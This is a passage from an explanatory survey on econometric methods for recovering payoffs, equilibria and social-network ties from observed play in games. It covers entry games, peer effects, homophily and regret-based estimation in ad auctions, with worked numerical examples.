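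Even if we exclude constant payoffs, some payoffs still fit any observed actions. If each user enjoys the other's posts but doesn't care whether they post themselves, payoffs vary from evening to evening and every combination of actions is still an equilibrium. The budget tests avoided this problem by assuming that players prefer more to less. No assumption about posting is equally natural, because some people like posting and others don't, so the analyst has to restrict payoffs in some other way or find information beyond the actions.

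### One game with two equilibria

Now suppose not posting earns 0, posting alone earns −1 because nobody replies, and posting together earns each user 0.5. Both posting is an equilibrium, because either user would lose 0.5 by stopping, and so is neither posting, because either would lose 1 by starting. The payoffs do not determine which one occurs. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each user posts with probability 2/3 and exactly one of them posts on 4/9 of evenings.

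Over ten evenings, both users post on six and neither posts on the other four. This record fits two users who respond to each other and switch between the two pure equilibria. It also fits two users who ignore each other but both follow football. If posting is worth 0.5 to each of them on match days and −1 on other days, each is choosing the best action every evening. An analyst who does not know about the football cannot tell these explanations apart.

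The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of players. Twenty separate pairs with these payoffs have 2^20 pure equilibria, or 1,048,576, because each pair can settle on posting or not posting independently. Equilibrium still rules out most outcomes, since 40 users can act in 2^40 ways and only about one in a million of these has every pair matching. But it barely limits how active the network will be, since the number of people posting could be any even number from 0 to 40.

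### Bounds for an entry game

Economists met the same problem when they studied firms deciding whether to enter a market. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes their early solutions. One was to allow only models with a single possible outcome, but this required at least one firm to be unaffected by its rival, which removed the interaction they wanted to measure. Another was to predict how many firms enter but not which ones, which worked only if the firms were fairly similar. A third was to assume a rule for choosing among equilibria, for example that the more profitable firm moves first. Researchers often cannot tell from the data whether such a rule is right, and the choice of rule can change the results.

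Tamer (2003) and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) did not assume a rule for which equilibrium firms reach when there are several. Even without such a rule, an outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium, alone or with others.

Suppose two firms are considering many markets. In each market, each firm's profit from entering alone is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5 million dollars, independently of the other firm's. A rival's entry lowers that profit by 2 million. Entry is then unprofitable for each firm in 50% of markets, profitable only without a rival in 20%, and profitable even with one in 30%. Both firms know all the profits, but the analyst sees only who enters.

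| | Firm 2 unprofitable (50%) | Firm 2 profitable only alone (20%) | Firm 2 always profitable (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 unprofitable (50%) | Neither enters | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 enters |
| Firm 1 profitable only alone (20%) | Firm 1 enters | One enters, but it could be either | Firm 2 enters |
| Firm 1 always profitable (30%) | Firm 1 enters | Firm 1 enters | Both enter |

Neither firm enters in 25% of markets (50% × 50%), and both enter in 9% (30% × 30%). Firm 1 entering alone is the only equilibrium in 10% + 15% + 6% = 31% of markets. It is one of two equilibria in another 4%, the middle cell. Firm 1 should therefore be alone in 31% to 35% of markets, and so should firm 2.

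Usually the analyst works in the other direction, inferring the payoffs from the observed shares. Suppose the record shows neither firm in 25% of markets, both in 9%, and each firm alone in 33%. The analyst knows the range of profits but not how much each firm loses when the other enters. Call these losses c₁ and c₂, in millions.

The share of markets with both firms gives

(5 − c₁)/10 × (5 − c₂)/10 = 0.09.

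Firm 1 can be alone only where it would be profitable alone and firm 2 would not be profitable alongside it, so

0.5 × (5 + c₂)/10 ≥ 0.33,

which means that c₂ is at least 1.6. The same condition for firm 2 means that c₁ is at least 1.6. Combined with the first equation, this puts each loss between 1.6 and about 2.35 million, with a larger loss for one firm implying a smaller one for the other. Economists call all the values that fit the data equally well the identified set. Here it is a short curve that includes the true values of 2 and 2.

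Assuming a rule for which firm enters when either could would have given a single pair of estimates. They would be 2 and 2 if the analyst assumed that a coin toss decides, and 2.35 and 1.6 if the analyst assumed that firm 1 always enters. The data are the same in both cases, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption.

The identified set can also be empty. If firm 1 had been alone in 60% of markets, no values of the losses would fit, because it would be profitable alone in only half of all markets. The analyst would then have to reject either equilibrium play or an assumption about profits. Weaker assumptions make such a rejection harder. If the analyst did not know how often each firm would be profitable alone, and allowed markets that are good for one to be bad for the other, the original record would fit two firms that do not affect each other.

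Molinari explains that with two firms and two actions, these bounds use everything the model implies. In the two-firm game, the upper bounds of 35% for each firm entering alone add up to 70%, although exactly one firm enters in only 66% of markets, but the exact shares for "neither" and "both" rule out the excess. With more firms or actions, the bounds can let in payoffs that do not fit, so the analyst has to check combinations of outcomes as well as single ones. Three firms have eight possible outcomes, which gives 254 combinations to check, counting single outcomes but not none or all of them.

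Ciliberto and Tamer used their bounds to study which routes US airlines choose to serve, allowing each airline to affect its rivals differently. They found that the large airlines' effects on competitors differed from those of Southwest and other low-cost carriers. An airline's effect on its competitors also increased with its presence at the airports.

Listing every equilibrium is impractical with many players, but sometimes the analyst needs only the extremes. If players always become more willing to act when others do, there is an equilibrium with the least activity and one with the most. For the twenty pairs, nobody posts in the first and everybody posts in the second. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, calculates such extremes to decide whom to target in a network when nobody knows which equilibrium will follow. Wang chooses the policy whose worst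 possible outcome is best.

Wang applied this to data on microfinance in 43 Indian villages and found that households encouraged each other's take-up in 16 of them. In those 16, the estimated worst case under the new policy was better than the estimated best case under the lender's policy. This comparison is a prediction from a fitted model, not a trial result, so it depends on the estimated payoffs being right.

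### Measuring the identified set

The entry-game bounds require the analyst to know how the unseen part of profits is distributed. Ziani and colleagues assume only that payoffs differ from round to round by no more than a known amount. They also allow correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate using a shared signal. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

The analyst sees how often each combination of actions occurs in each version of the game. In equilibrium, no other action would have given a player a higher average payoff than the one the player used, given what the other player does. With the frequencies known, these conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs, so a solver can search the whole identified set efficiently without listing equilibria or assuming how players choose among them.

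Suppose the two users from the earlier example have the same payoffs. Let a be the payoff from posting when the other user also posts, b the payoff from posting alone, and 0 the payoff from not posting. Evenings when both post imply that a ≥ 0, and evenings when neither posts imply that b ≤ 0. The original record implies nothing more about the payoffs, so a and b could both be zero.

Now suppose the platform changes the payoffs by known amounts:

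- It offers both users a bonus of 0.8 for posting, and neither posts. Posting alone would still not have paid, so b + 0.8 ≤ 0 and b is at most −0.8.
- It offers user 1 a bonus of 1.2 and charges user 2 a fee of 1, and only user 1 posts. User 1's choice shows that b is at least −1.2, and user 2's shows that a is at most 1.

The analyst now knows that a is between 0 and 1 and b is between −1.2 and −0.8. If the users' payoffs could also have shifted by up to 0.1 in any round for unknown reasons, the ranges widen by 0.1 at each end, to between −0.1 and 1.1 for a and between −1.3 and −0.7 for b. Posting alone must still leave a user worse off, so the constant game no longer fits.

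Ziani and colleagues measure the size of the set by its diameter, the largest difference in any one payoff between two games that both fit the data. Here it is 1.2, the width of the range for a. To find the diameter, a solver looks for the two consistent games that differ most in one payoff, then repeats the search for every other payoff. A game with two players who each have two actions has eight payoffs, so it needs eight searches. If the diameter is large, a better estimation method will not help, because games with very different payoffs fit the data equally well.

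The analyst can also shrink the set by observing what players earned. If the record includes their average payoffs, and the frequencies of the combinations of actions vary enough between rounds, the analyst can recover the payoffs approximately. If each combination is the only one played in some round, the error in any payoff is at most twice the largest shift between rounds. If the players do nearly the same thing in every round, the error can be very large.

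Knowing more about the game can shrink the set further. Ziani and colleagues simulated ten firms in Cournot competition, with a known demand curve and constant marginal costs averaging about 0.01. The set's diameter was about a third of that average with one observation, about 3% with ten, and under 1% with 100. The costs were easy to recover because a firm's marginal cost can be worked out from its output when the demand curve is known. The two users' choices, by contrast, show only whether posting was better than not posting.

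### Many players with two actions

*Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2012) studies networks too large for an analyst to write down every payoff. It uses linear influence games, in which each player chooses +1 or −1. Player i multiplies each other player j's action by a weight w_ij, adds the results, and chooses +1 if the total is above a threshold b_i and −1 if it is below. A positive weight means i tends to copy j, and a weight of zero means i ignores j.

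For the two users, let posting be +1 and not posting be −1. A weight of 3 and a threshold of 1 give the right behaviour. If the other user posts, the total is 3, which is above the threshold, so the user posts. If the other doesn't, the total is −3, so the user doesn't post.

Without a restriction of this kind, the analyst could find payoffs that make exactly the recorded combinations equilibria. Those payoffs would fit the record perfectly but predict nothing new. Even with the restriction, setting every weight and threshold to zero makes all 2^n combinations of n players' actions equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz therefore score a game higher for having equilibria that appear in the record and lower for having too many equilibria.

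In this model, the record is partly noise. With probability q, the players' actions are an equilibrium, and each equilibrium is equally likely. Otherwise, they are some other combination of actions, and each of those is also equally likely. The more equilibria a game has, the lower the probability of each one, because q is divided equally among them.

In one example, the actions of two pairs of users can combine in 16 ways. In 100 records, each of the four combinations in which both pairs match occurs 20 times, and the other 12 combinations share the remaining 20 records. The last column of the table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the recorded combinations under each game, using the best value of q.

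| Game | Equilibria | Records that are equilibria | Typical probability of a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares what they do | 16 | 100% | 6.3% |
| Two separate pairs | 4 | 80% | 12.2% |
| Everyone copies everyone | 2 | 40% | 7.9% |
| Everyone always posts | 1 | 20% | 6.9% |

The first game covers every record but does no better than guessing. The two separate pairs leave out a fifth of the records, yet they fit best because they cover the other four-fifths with only four equilibria.

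The general formula depends on two shares: r, the share of records that are equilibria, and s, the share of all possible combinations that are equilibria. With the best q, the average logarithm of a record's probability is

r log(r/s) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − s)) − n log 2.

When r equals s, the game covers no more of the record than chance would, and the first two terms add up to zero. Their sum grows as r rises above s.

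Calculating s is hard because nobody knows an efficient way to count the equilibria of a large linear influence game. But Honorio and Ortiz prove that, with high probability, s is small when there are many players. They can therefore leave out the penalty and look for a game in which as many records as possible are equilibria, while avoiding games in which players are always indifferent between their actions. One practical method is to predict each player's action from everyone else's using logistic regression, a standard technique for yes-or-no outcomes.

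### Why the equilibria are easier to recover than the payoffs

Many different payoffs produce the same equilibria. For the two users, both posting and neither posting are the only pure equilibria for any positive weight, as long as the threshold lies between minus the weight and plus the weight. Posting together could be worth 0.5 or 100 to each of them, and observing more evenings of the same kind would not narrow this down.

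The network is just as hard to recover. Honorio and Ortiz give three games with three players in which the only equilibria are all choosing +1 and all choosing −1. In the first, player 2 copies player 1 and player 3 copies player 2; in the second, players 2 and 3 both copy player 1; in the third, everyone copies everyone. Because the games share the same equilibria, they fit any record equally well. An analyst may prefer one with fewer links because it is simpler, but the record is no evidence that it is the true one.

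The set of equilibria, however, can be inferred from a long enough record if each equilibrium occurs more often than any combination that isn't one. The estimated payoffs don't have to be exact either. If the analyst estimates the users' weight as 2.5 instead of 3, and their threshold as 1.4 instead of 1, both users still respond the same way, so the equilibria don't change. But if a player is indifferent at an equilibrium, even the smallest error can reverse the estimated choice.

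*Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) uses this leeway to show that the logistic method can recover the exact set of equilibria from few records. In a game of n players, each influenced by at most k others, the number of records needed grows as k² log n when each player's action is misrecorded independently and the number of equilibria stays fixed. It grows as k⁴ log n when a fixed share of records are equilibria. No method can succeed in every such game with fewer than about k log n records. The result requires every player to have a clear preference at every equilibrium. The method works best when equilibria are a small share of all combinations of actions and the noise is spread evenly over the rest.

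*On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) allows more than two actions and does not require clear preferences, but needs many more records. Its main theorem guarantees only that the estimated set contains all the true equilibria. Excluding false ones as well takes more data. The table shows how quickly the sufficient number of records grows in each case.

| Game and goal | Growth in records | Increase from 20 to 400 players |
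|---|---|---|
| Two actions, few links, exact set | k² log n to k⁴ log n | 2 times |
| Any number of actions, few links, no true equilibrium missing | kn log² n | 80 times |
| Any number of actions, few links, exact set | kn³ log² n | 32,000 times |
| Any number of actions, many links, no true equilibrium missing | n² log n | 800 times |
| Any number of actions, many links, exact set | n⁴ log n | 320,000 times |

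These are rates of growth, and the actual number of records needed also depends on the noise. Honorio also proves that no method can always succeed if the number of records grows more slowly than kn log² n, or n² log n when there are many links. But the proof uses a game whose single equilibrium almost never appears. With 20 players and two actions each, it would appear in about two of every million records. Far fewer records could be enough for real data with a stronger signal.

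Ghoshal and Honorio found that their method needs more records when the noise is very low, because the data then repeat the same few equilibria and contain little evidence of how players respond to anything else. In the extreme case, where two users always both post, no method could tell from their record whether it would also be an equilibrium for neither to post, or whether each would post whatever the other did.

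## Separating influence between players from similarity and shared signals

Connected players often act alike, but not always because they respond to each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may be following Joey, the two may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing, which gives each a reason to jump whatever the other does. Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian is following him. The following case is also the only one that involves strategic interaction, in which one player's action changes another's best response.

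### The reflection problem

Suppose the analyst knows who belongs to which group, and there are no hidden similarities or shared news. Each player's action is

y = βȳ + γx + δx̄,

where x is something the analyst sees about the player and the bars are averages over the group, including the player. If the players are pupils, y could be hours of study and x their parents' education. Then β measures how much pupils respond to how hard the class studies, and δ measures the direct effect of having classmates with educated parents. Only β is strategic. This equation can describe a best response, so a group in which everyone follows it is at a Nash equilibrium.

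Let β be 0.5, γ be 1 and δ be 0. Averaging both sides over the group gives ȳ = 0.5ȳ + x̄, so ȳ = 2x̄. Putting this back into the equation gives

y = x + x̄.

If β is 0, γ is 1 and δ is 1, the equation is again y = x + x̄, although no one is responding to anyone's action. The equation is the same whenever γ is 1 and δ is 1 − 2β, so more data of this kind cannot narrow down β.

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) named this the reflection problem because a group's average behaviour reflects its members' own behaviour. The two explanations imply different effects from an intervention. If a tutor made one pupil in a group of three study an extra hour, the other two would each study an extra quarter of an hour under the first explanation and no longer than before under the second.

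Groups of different sizes can solve the problem if each player responds to the average action of the others. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0, a player's x also affects its own action indirectly, because the others respond to the player's action and the player responds to theirs. Raising x by 1 raises the player's action by 1.33 in a group of two but by only 1.05 in a group of ten. With β at 0, the increase is 1 in both. If all the groups are the same size, other values of γ and δ can reproduce the pattern with β at 0.

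### Friends of friends

*Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows that a network in which players have different neighbours provides another solution. Suppose three players are in a line, with player 2 linked to players 1 and 3, who are not linked to each other. The bars now stand for averages over a player's neighbours.

If players respond to actions (β = 0.5, γ = 1, δ = 0), raising player 3's x by 6 raises player 2's action by 2 and player 1's by 1. Player 3's x affects player 1's action only through player 2's action, so dividing player 1's change by player 2's gives β = 1/2. If players respond only to characteristics (β = 0, γ = 1, δ = 1), the same increase in player 3's x doesn't change player 1's action.

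The general condition uses a matrix G, whose row i contains the weights that player i gives to the other players. For the line,

| G | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix G², which is G multiplied by itself, contains the weights on friends of friends. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analyst can recover β, γ and δ if none of I, G and G² is a weighted sum of the other two and βγ + δ is not zero. When βγ + δ is zero, the two kinds of influence are absent or cancel out. In the line, the entry for players 1 and 3 is ½ in G² but 0 in both I and G, so G² cannot be a weighted sum of I and G.

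A shared signal makes the condition stricter. Suppose news that the analyst can't see raises everyone's action in some networks, and players in those networks also tend to have a higher x. The analyst can remove the effect of the news by comparing players within the same network, but then G³ must also not be a combination of I, G and G². The three-player line fails this test because G³ equals G. The differences between its players' actions are the same whether β is 0.5 and δ is 0, or β is 0 and δ is ⅓. A line of four players meets the condition because its end players are three steps apart.

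Meeting the condition does not guarantee a useful estimate. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (Canen and Chadha, 2026) shows that the method can fail when players have very few ties, because there are too few friends of friends to learn from, or very many, because friends of friends then add little information beyond friends. In data on armed groups in the Second Congo War, the median group had one ally and one enemy. When Canen and Chadha accounted for how little information this gave, the confidence intervals for the groups' effects on each other became much wider and included zero.

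Averaging over many neighbours causes a related problem, even in an experiment. Suppose an analyst gives a bonus to a random half of all players. Among players with 4 neighbours, the share of neighbours who get it has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 100 neighbours it is 5 points, and with 10,000 it is half a point, so the average is nearly the same for everyone and the analyst has little variation to compare. Hayes and Levin (2024), in *Peer effects in the linear-in-means model may be inestimable even when identified*, prove that standard least-squares estimates can remain wrong however large such a network grows. Wang and Jadbabaie (2025), in *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation*, find that the problem does not arise if players respond to the total of their neighbours' characteristics and actions instead of the average, as long as they have different numbers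 of neighbours. However, the analyst cannot choose whether players respond to the total or the average.

### Hidden similarity

We have assumed so far that ties are unrelated to players' hidden traits, but similar people tend to form ties, which sociologists call homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and who both then gain weight because of their injuries.

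Shalizi and Thomas show that hidden similarity can look exactly like influence. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and friends tend to have similar traits. Joey's past action is evidence of his own traits and so of Ian's, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's past action therefore helps to predict Ian's next one, even if Ian pays no attention to him.

Suppose half the users of a social network are football fans, and nine friendships in ten are between two fans or two non-fans. Fans post on 80% of evenings and others on 20%, and nobody looks at what friends do. A user then posts on 64% of evenings when a given friend posted the evening before, and on 36% when the friend did not. Taking the user's own past into account doesn't remove the gap. Among users who posted the evening before, 75% post again if their friend also posted that evening, and 55% if the friend did not. The gap would vanish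 if the analyst could see who the fans were, because a fan posts on 80% of evenings whatever a friend did.

The friends-of-friends method cannot avoid this problem. It assumes that player 3's x is connected to player 1's action only through player 2. If players choose friends with similar hidden traits, and those traits are related to x, then player 3's x also gives information about player 1. Bramoullé and his co-authors acknowledge that their method gives wrong answers if popular students befriend each other and join more activities, and the analyst cannot see popularity.

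One-sided friendships can appear to show influence even when there is none. They had seemed useful for detecting it because, if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who did not influence each other. Each had a hidden trait, tended to know people with similar values of it, and preferred to name friends with mid-range values. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the estimated effect of the named friend on the person naming them was larger than the estimated effect in the other direction.

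Influence can also be mistaken for similarity. In another of their simulations, people first chose by tossing a coin and then kept copying their friends. Because friends tended to be of the same social type, each type came to favour a different choice. An analyst could easily conclude that the two types had different preferences, when their members had only copied their friends.

### Ways to separate the explanations

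The most direct solution is to randomise. In the football example, the analyst could pay a random half of the users to post and see whether their friends post more. The payments are unrelated to who likes football, so a difference between the friends of paid and unpaid users would be evidence of influence, but of strategic influence only if friends respond to the posts and not to the payments themselves. When players have many neighbours, the analyst can also pay a larger share of users in some parts of the network than in others, so that average posting among neighbours differs from player to player.

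Choosing people's friends at random, as when a college assigns roommates by lottery, removes homophily but not shared surroundings as a reason for similar behavior. Two roommates may both sleep badly because their street is noisy.

Panel data, which follow the same players over many rounds, let the analyst compare each player's actions across rounds. This removes the effect of any trait that always raises a player's action by the same amount. It doesn't remove the effect of a trait that changes how fast the action changes over time, as the hidden trait did in Shalizi and Thomas's simulation of one-sided friendships.

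*Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) proposes handling shared news by comparing different types of player in the same network, so that an unseen effect common to all of them cancels out. This works only if the news affects each type equally. If a big match makes only fans post more, comparing fans with other users does not remove the match's effect.

A third approach is to model how ties form. If fans mostly befriend fans, the network will contain two dense clusters, and the analyst can use a player's cluster in place of the hidden trait. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proves that when ties depend only on each player's community, the chance of putting even one player in the wrong community shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Comparing players within communities then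 gives a reliable estimate of influence.

This works only if the communities capture every hidden trait that affects both ties and actions. The model also treats ties as independent once the traits are fixed, so it assumes that people don't form ties through mutual friends. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extends the approach to several networks and to nonlinear influence, and allows for uncertainty about the estimated positions. Um applied it to secondary-school teachers who seek advice from each other.

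Many studies still rule out similarity and shared signals by assumption. Lin and Vella (2024), in *Endogenous Treatment Models with Social Interactions*, model exercise and self-esteem among friends as two games, and find that people's exercise depends on how much they expect their friends to exercise. They say they assume that the choice of friends is unrelated to the players' hidden traits and that friends share no information unseen by the researcher. Their finding is evidence of strategic interaction only if both assumptions hold.

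### When the analyst cannot see the network

Manski showed that an analyst cannot infer from behaviour alone which groups matter to players. For example, data on pupils' ability, ethnicity and achievement will fit two different explanations. Pupils may mirror the achievement of others with the same ability and ethnicity, with ability having no direct effect, or achievement may depend directly on ability and ethnicity, with no influence between pupils.

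Following the same players over time can help, because the analyst then sees who reacts when one player's circumstances change. De Paula, Rasul and Souza (2019), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, use the linear model but treat every tie as unknown. In one of their examples, a regression gives the following responses:

| | Player 1's x rises by 1 | Player 2's x rises by 1 | Player 3's x rises by 1 |
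|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's action | 0.604 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Player 2's action | 0.681 | 0.604 | 0 |
| Player 3's action | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Player 3 neither affects the others nor responds to them, so it has no ties, and its response of 0.4 to its own x must be γ. Players 1 and 2 are linked. When player 1's x rises by 1, player 1's action rises by γ plus β times the change in player 2's action, so 0.604 = 0.4 + 0.681β and β is 0.3. When player 2's x rises by 1, player 1's action rises by δ plus β times the change in player 2's action, so 0.681 = δ + 0.3 × 0.604 and δ is 0.5.

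The calculation assumes that all players share the same β, γ and δ, that ties do not change between rounds, and that each player's x varies enough for the regression to separate its effects from those of the other players' x. At least one player's weights must add up to a known total, because otherwise doubling every weight and halving β and δ would fit the data equally well. Influence must fade as it passes along the network, and players must differ in how strongly their own influence returns to them through their neighbours.

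Without the last two assumptions, very different networks can fit the same data. De Paula and his co-authors describe five players in a circle, each linked to the two beside it, with β = 0.5, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. A network that links each player only to the two not beside it produces exactly the same responses with β = 1.5, γ = 1 and δ = −2.5.

The number of possible ties is also a practical problem. The 48 mainland US states have 2,256 possible one-way ties, but the tax data that de Paula and colleagues analysed cover only 53 years. Their estimator therefore favours networks with few ties. In simulations with only five rounds, it found most of the true ties and correctly left out over 85% of the absent ones. However, if 100 of the 2,256 ties were real, wrongly including 15% of the rest would add about 323 false ties. Accuracy improved rapidly with more rounds.

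The estimated network has fewer ties between states than there are shared borders, and some of its ties link distant states. Delaware, known for its low taxes, has an especially strong influence on other states. There is no record of the true ties to check these results against, so the results depend on the model's assumptions.

Actions alone reveal less about ties, because different networks can have the same equilibria, as in the three copying games earlier. In *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (2017), Ghoshal and Honorio extend their logistic method for recovering equilibria to games with any number of actions, assuming a player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour. If each player has few neighbours, the sufficient number of records still grows only with the logarithm of the number of players.

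Recent work uses other partial information. *Recovering Unobserved Network Links from Aggregated Relational Data* (2025) combines a list of players and their groups with counts of how many ties players have to each group. This gives a probability for each tie, so an analyst who treats every tie with a probability above 50% as real is adding an assumption. *Inference in an interactive multi-type branching network* (2026) uses only players' total activity, without data on who interacted with whom. Its method can fail when some players do not respond to others, so a sparse network can make the problem harder.

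An analyst who only wants to know whether players influence each other may not need to recover the ties between them. *Testing for Peer Effects without Specifying the Network Structure* (2023) offers such a test for a linear model. The test can detect influence unless all players are linked to each other and influence each other equally.

### How a missing tie creates a false deviator

In the earlier game with three competing firms in a line, each firm's best response is 9 minus half its neighbours' total output. At equilibrium, the outer firms produce 9 units each and the middle firm produces nothing. Suppose the analyst knows the payoff formula but has missed the tie between firms 2 and 3. Firm 2 then seems to have only one competitor and a best response of 4.5 units, so it appears to give up a profit of 10.125 by producing nothing. In fact, producing 4.5 units would lose it 10.125. The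 analyst would therefore mistakenly flag firm 2, but not firms 1 and 3, which still appear to be playing best responses.

A false tie can have the opposite effect. If two firms do not compete, each should produce 9 units. An analyst who thinks they do compete would accept 6 units each as an equilibrium, although both firms are producing too little.

Observing several rounds can help reveal a missing tie. Suppose the amount firm 3 would produce on its own falls from 9 to 7 to 5, perhaps because its costs rise, and all three firms stay at equilibrium.

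| Firm 3's output on its own | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Firm 3 produces | Firm 2's apparent best response | Firm 2's apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The apparent shortfall is always half of firm 3's output, which is exactly the effect of the missing tie. A firm deviating for its own reasons would be unlikely to follow a supposedly unlinked firm so closely. Before flagging a player, an analyst can therefore check whether its apparent mistakes track the actions of any supposedly unlinked player. *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links* (2025) develops a formal test for missing ties in a model of teams and applies it to academic publications.

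Such a pattern could also come from an unseen signal that affects both firms, such as a change in fuel prices that lowers firm 2's costs whenever it raises firm 3's. To distinguish influence from a shared signal, the analyst needs a change that directly affects only firm 3, such as a subsidy awarded by lottery. If firm 2 then cuts its output by more than its known tie to firm 1 can explain, it is responding to firm 3.

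## Telling equilibrium from learning, error and agreement

Players can respond to each other without being at equilibrium. Suppose the two competing firms, whose equilibrium is 6 units each, both keep producing 4.5. They may still be learning or making mistakes. They may have agreed to hold output down, since both earn more that way, or they may have drifted into low output without any agreement.

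| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Actions keep changing, and players miss fewer gains over time | Early rounds compared with late ones |
| Error | Players make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones | The same players facing different payoffs |
| Agreement | Each player passes up gains that would cost the others more | A cost change that affects only one player |
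| Learned cooperation | The same as agreement, but it emerges from trial and error | How play developed, and what follows a departure |

### Regret and correlated equilibrium

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by using one fixed action throughout, if the others had still done what they did. A firm that produces 4.5 units while its rival also produces 4.5 earns 20.25. It could have earned about 22.78 by producing 6.75, so its regret is 2.53.

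Many simple learning rules push a player's average regret towards zero whatever the other players do. For example, a player can keep a running total of what each action would have earned and choose actions with higher totals more often. The player does not need to know the others' payoffs or predict their actions.

Having no regret on average is necessary but not sufficient for players to be at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors never tie, and the six other outcomes occur equally often. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each player averages 0 and would also have averaged 0 with any fixed action, so neither has regret. But they are not at a Nash equilibrium, because whenever one plays rock, the other plays paper or scissors, and switching from rock to scissors in those rounds would have earned 0.5 on average.

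Such a record is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which means no player would gain by committing to a fixed action in advance. A correlated equilibrium is stricter. If a mediator drew a combination of actions and privately told each player its part, no player would gain by disobeying any instruction. The rock-paper-scissors record fails this condition, because a player told to play rock should play scissors. The record of the two social-network users, who both posted on six evenings and both stayed silent on four, meets it because each user does best by matching the other.

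The rock-paper-scissors players would tend to pass Gauthier and colleagues' payoff test, because its scores grow only if some fixed action would have earned more than the actions they played. Checking whether the players choose independently works better. At the Nash equilibrium, ten rounds in a row without a tie would occur only 1.7% of the time.

### Inferring payoffs from low regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer what bidders think an item is worth by assuming that they have low regret, not that they are at equilibrium. Suppose a bidder keeps changing its bid, wins 30% of rounds and pays 0.15 a round on average. The analyst replays the auctions and finds that a fixed higher bid would have won 50% of rounds for 0.35 a round, and a fixed lower bid 10% for 0.03. If each win is worth v and the bidder has no regret, then

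0.3v − 0.15 ≥ 0.5v − 0.35, so v is at most 1.0, and

0.3v − 0.15 ≥ 0.1v − 0.03, so v is at least 0.6.

Allowing a regret of 0.05 loosens both inequalities by that amount and widens the range to between 0.35 and 1.25. Checking more alternative bids can narrow this range but cannot widen it.

Sometimes no value of v is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid would have cost only 0.25 a round, the first inequality would require v to be at most 0.5, which contradicts the second. The smallest possible regret is then 0.01, at v = 0.55.

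The analyst does not observe regret, so each possible level of regret has its own range of possible player values. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* shows that the estimated set approaches the true set almost as fast as estimates that assume equilibrium converge, but more data do not shrink the true set to a point. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), which applies the method to six advertising markets, likewise finds that, unlike equilibrium methods, it cannot determine bidders' values exactly.

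Nekipelov and his co-authors tried the method on search advertising at Bing, where advertisers bid for clicks and pay the lowest bid that would have kept their position. They followed nine accounts from one industry for a week, chosen because their advertisers changed bids often. For each listing (an ad with its own bid), they estimated the advertiser's value per click as the one that implied the least regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Regret was almost zero for about 30% of the listings in an account and spread fairly evenly up to 40% for the rest. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values.

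Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on the listings where their regret was higher. The researchers could not check this explanation or their estimates of the advertisers' values, because only the advertisers knew the true values.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check estimates of bidders' values because they had assigned those values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five, and each group competed in 1,500 simulated ad auctions over 25 minutes. Bids never settled, and people changed them more often as the session went on. Under the payment rule that search engines commonly use, only 13.3% of the auctions had bids consistent with the equilibrium that one standard method assumes, for any set of bidder values.

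The regret method's error in that setting was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. Under another payment rule, which makes it optimal to bid one's true value, the regret method and averaging each person's bids both had errors of about 23.4%.

Regret fell during the sessions, as it would if players were learning, but it also depended on their randomly assigned values. In the second half, bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than 50% because they kept overbidding for better positions. High regret is therefore weak evidence that a player is still learning.

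In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti got better estimates by averaging all possible values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises. In one of their games, a player chooses Up or Down. Up pays an unknown amount x if the opponent plays Left and nothing otherwise, and Down pays 9 or 10. The opponent played Left in 68% of rounds, and the player chose Up in 11%.

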